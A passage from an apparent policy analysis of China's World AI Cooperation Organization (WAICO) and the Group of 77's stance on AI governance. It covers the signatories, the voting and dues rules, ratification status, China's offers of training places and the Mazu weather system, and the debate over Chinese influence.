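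Members also disagree about whom to work with. In May the Group criticised restrictions on technology flows. In June, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, led by the United States, which imposes the best-known restrictions. El Salvador was co-chairing the UN dialogue at the time. A small state can, without hypocrisy, ask for fair rules at the UN and accept the best terms available elsewhere until it gets them. But each separate deal reduces the Group's bargaining power.

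China makes the Group's position even more awkward. The caucus issues these statements as the Group of 77 and China, and in May it complained that a small number of countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control AI's data, infrastructure and computing power. China has about 15% of the computing power in the UN panel's count, far more than any other member of the caucus. If those who profit most from AI should pay into the fund, Chinese companies and the Chinese state should too, but the Group has not asked them to in its statements.

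## The World AI Cooperation Organization

Since July 2026, China has been able to offer the other members of the developing countries' caucus membership in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. WAICO is open to every state, gives each member one vote and aims to narrow the gap in AI between countries. None of its known terms limits what AI systems anyone may build.

### From proposal to signature

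Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at China's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The proposal followed from a 2023 initiative in which, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), China stressed national sovereignty over AI and called for AI to be a global public good. SESEC is a project that monitors Chinese standards policy on behalf of European standards bodies.

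On the same day, the conference issued the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which describes AI as a possible "international public good" that also brings unprecedented risks. Its thirteen points include data centres, energy use, technical standards, safety testing and help for developing countries. As a conference document, the plan is not legally binding on any state.

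Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, expected the body to begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. Before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, no government had formally announced that it would join, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Kazakhstan published the draft for public comment, but the comment period closed on 15 July, the day before Kazakhstan signed, according to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*.

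### Who signed and who stayed out

Twenty-nine states signed at the ceremony, which UN Secretary-General Guterres attended. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 12 August the total was 38, according to China's foreign minister, Wang Yi.

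SESEC names 37 of them:

| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Asia (16, counting Russia) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
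| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and people. That looks high for population, since they have about 3.3 billion inhabitants, or about 40% of the world's total. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

Most of the 37 signatories are middle-income countries. The World Bank's 2025 classification put only Russia, Oman and Brunei in the high-income group, and only Mozambique, Sudan and Togo in the low-income one. Eleven signatories were among the 44 countries on the UN's list of least developed countries when they signed. So most of the poorest states, which have the strongest claim to assistance, have not joined.

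No G7 or EU member signed. In *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Anna Sytnik lists India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among those that stayed out. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore is considering its invitation. Sytnik thinks India keeps its distance because it wants to speak for developing countries itself. Seven of the eleven BRICS members signed, but the group's September declaration welcomed the Shanghai conference and did not mention the new organisation.

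### What the agreement says

Russia's foreign ministry has published the text, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through its main articles. The organisation's purposes include making AI available to all, closing the AI divide between countries and addressing risks together. It may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI systems with countries that supply them, supporting training, joint research and open-source software, and aligning members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

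The organization has two permanent organs, a Council of all members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects its chairperson with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement sets no order of rotation. Any state may apply to join, and the Council approves applications.

The Council can meet if two-thirds of its members attend, and it first seeks consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The table shows how these rules work when everyone present votes.

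| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes that carry a decision at a bare quorum | Votes that carry a decision with full attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras arrives at slightly lower numbers, 13 votes out of 29 members and one vote out of three. The second is possible only if the other member present abstains. His concern is still fair, because a body with "world" in its name could start work with three members.

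China has no veto on the Council, and if all 38 members voted, it would need twelve allies to block a proposal. This arrangement is more equal than the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, and far more equal than MIRI's draft treaty.

The firmest duty Magliveras identifies is to pay an annual contribution. The Council will set the scale from the classes that members occupy in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and may also consider each country's level of development and capacity to pay. In the postal union, the least developed countries pay half a unit and the top class pays 50 units. If the Council copied this scale and put China in the top class, Togo would pay a hundredth of China's contribution, although China's economy is well over a thousand times larger.

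The organisation can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council agrees and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes, and it can earn revenue from projects. Sytnik points out that the agreement does not cap any one donor's share, require a public register of gifts or include a procedure for conflicts of interest. An AI company could therefore help fund the organisation while it works on standards that apply to that company.

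### Whether it is in force

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China was the first to ratify, according to its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, quoted in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The standing committee of the National People's Congress made the decision, and the ministry announced it in the second week of November, according to Mchunu (2026), *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

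Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but later gives the same date for the Russian decree, which is more likely correct. China and Russia are the only signatories whose acceptance is widely reported, so in early December the organisation probably still needed one more ratification to exist in law. China calls the 38 signatories "founding members", but until they ratify, they have promised only not to defeat the agreement's purpose.

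Guo said that China would now get the organisation physically running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building in developing countries. This is a different starting point from the guidelines Ma described in 2025, and an easier one, since 38 governments will agree on training courses sooner than on ethical rules.

### What China has offered

The best-known offers come from a speech by President Xi Jinping on 17 July and are not terms of the agreement. According to Caixin Global (2026), he said China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. It would also set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and deploy Mazu, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

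If the 134 members of the Group of 77 shared the training places equally, each would get 37, or about seven a year. That could staff a small AI testing office in Lesotho if the trainees returned home, but it would hardly be noticeable in Indonesia. *WAICO* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that more than 40 countries already use Mazu, so it is unclear how much of the promise to 30 countries is new.

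The offers include no stated amount of compute, no guaranteed access to advanced models and no fund. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for the first two at the same conference. Analysts quoted in Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* divide power over AI into four layers: access to chips, the ability to train models, access to the best finished models and influence over standards. Xi's training places help a little with the ability to train models, but not with access to chips. China could not easily provide chips, because American controls limit its own supply of advanced chips and of the machines that make them. It can offer more on finished models, since Chinese companies already release many of theirs for anyone to download, but Cambodia had access to those before it signed.

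Xi addressed the offers to developing countries in general, and nothing in the published summaries reserves them for members. China's earlier help did not depend on membership either. Science and Technology Daily cites a supercomputer centre in Zimbabwe, a country not on SESEC's list. Countries can therefore refuse to sign without losing anything, which is kinder than conditional access, but signing also gives them no claim to anything.

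### Whether it constrains Chinese developers

The organisation does not appear to constrain China's own AI development. Magliveras describes no limit on training, no compulsory testing and no duty to report incidents. Military AI, including any system built for the Chinese army, is outside the organisation's remit. Xi promised in July to improve China's laws and ethical guidelines so that AI stays safe and controllable, but that is a promise about domestic policy that China can revise alone.

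Magliveras thinks the organisation could later adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. For example, the Council might vote 26 to 12, with China opposed, to require developers to let foreign experts test their strongest models before release. Even if the rule formally bound China, DeepSeek and Alibaba would still answer to Chinese law, and the organisation has no inspectors to send. Sytnik notes that members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. The rule would therefore not help a Kenyan hospital harmed by a Chinese model.

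Agreed standards could easily help Chinese firms. If members wrote their rules to match what Chinese products already do, those products would enter their markets with less trouble than American ones. Members might gain as well, because a small regulator saves money by using somebody else's standard. But it is unclear whether they could change a standard that suits them badly, such as one that tests models only in Chinese and English.

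### Equal votes and one host

Supporters point out that most developing countries were absent from earlier AI initiatives. Science and Technology Daily argues that existing frameworks largely serve developed countries' needs and neglect the AI divide and technology transfer. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as telling the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Guterres also called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, a warm description that stops short of endorsing the organisation's rules. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan thought it could become a leading institution in shaping global AI.

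Sytnik argues on more practical grounds that the UN can bring 193 states together to agree on principles but has no chips, cloud services or model licences to distribute. An organisation led by a country with a large AI industry might be able to supply some of these. She also regards the Western groups as closed clubs, which is only partly true, since the Paris Call and the Norway–Finland call are open for signature.

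Critics focus on China's role. Magliveras calls WAICO a project that one state has devised and so far carried out. China's government keeps the treaty documents and hosts the headquarters, and China is by far the strongest AI power among the signatories. Sytnik adds that equal votes do not mean equal influence over how decisions are prepared, and that the agreement does not provide for a permanent independent scientific body. A health ministry that doubted a proposed standard would have to find its own experts, while Beijing has thousands. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

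Suppose members' dues bring in $10 million a year and China gives another $90 million for projects. The other 37 members could together vote down any project they disliked, but they could not pay for an alternative.

Reliance on one donor is a modest risk for training courses and weather warnings, and the countries concerned rely on single donors for many other things. It matters more for standards and for judging which AI systems are safe, where experts from China and a second frontier power could find faults in each other's models. With the United States outside the organisation, the members have nobody of comparable skill to check what their host tells them.

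WAICO's low level of obligation is harder to count as a fault, since an agreement that mostly requires members to pay dues is unlikely to leave them worse off. But it also means that WAICO cannot limit the AI systems that might harm its members, because only an agreement that includes the builders of those systems could do that.

### Leaving, and belonging to both camps

A member can leave by giving at least one year's written notice, and it still owes any unpaid dues. That is reasonable for most members, but if China left, the others would have a year to replace the headquarters, the depositary and most of their technology, and would probably fail.

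The organisation also cannot make outsiders join. It does not restrict trade with them, so the United States loses little by staying away. The United States may have more influence over the members than they have over it. Three members, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, are subject to the American chip rule of November.

Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement in July. Neither group's rules forbid joining both. Sytnik reports that Washington has since drafted a warning that countries joining a rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American group. If the draft became policy, Kazakhstan would have to compare the two groups, and neither has yet promised it any chips.
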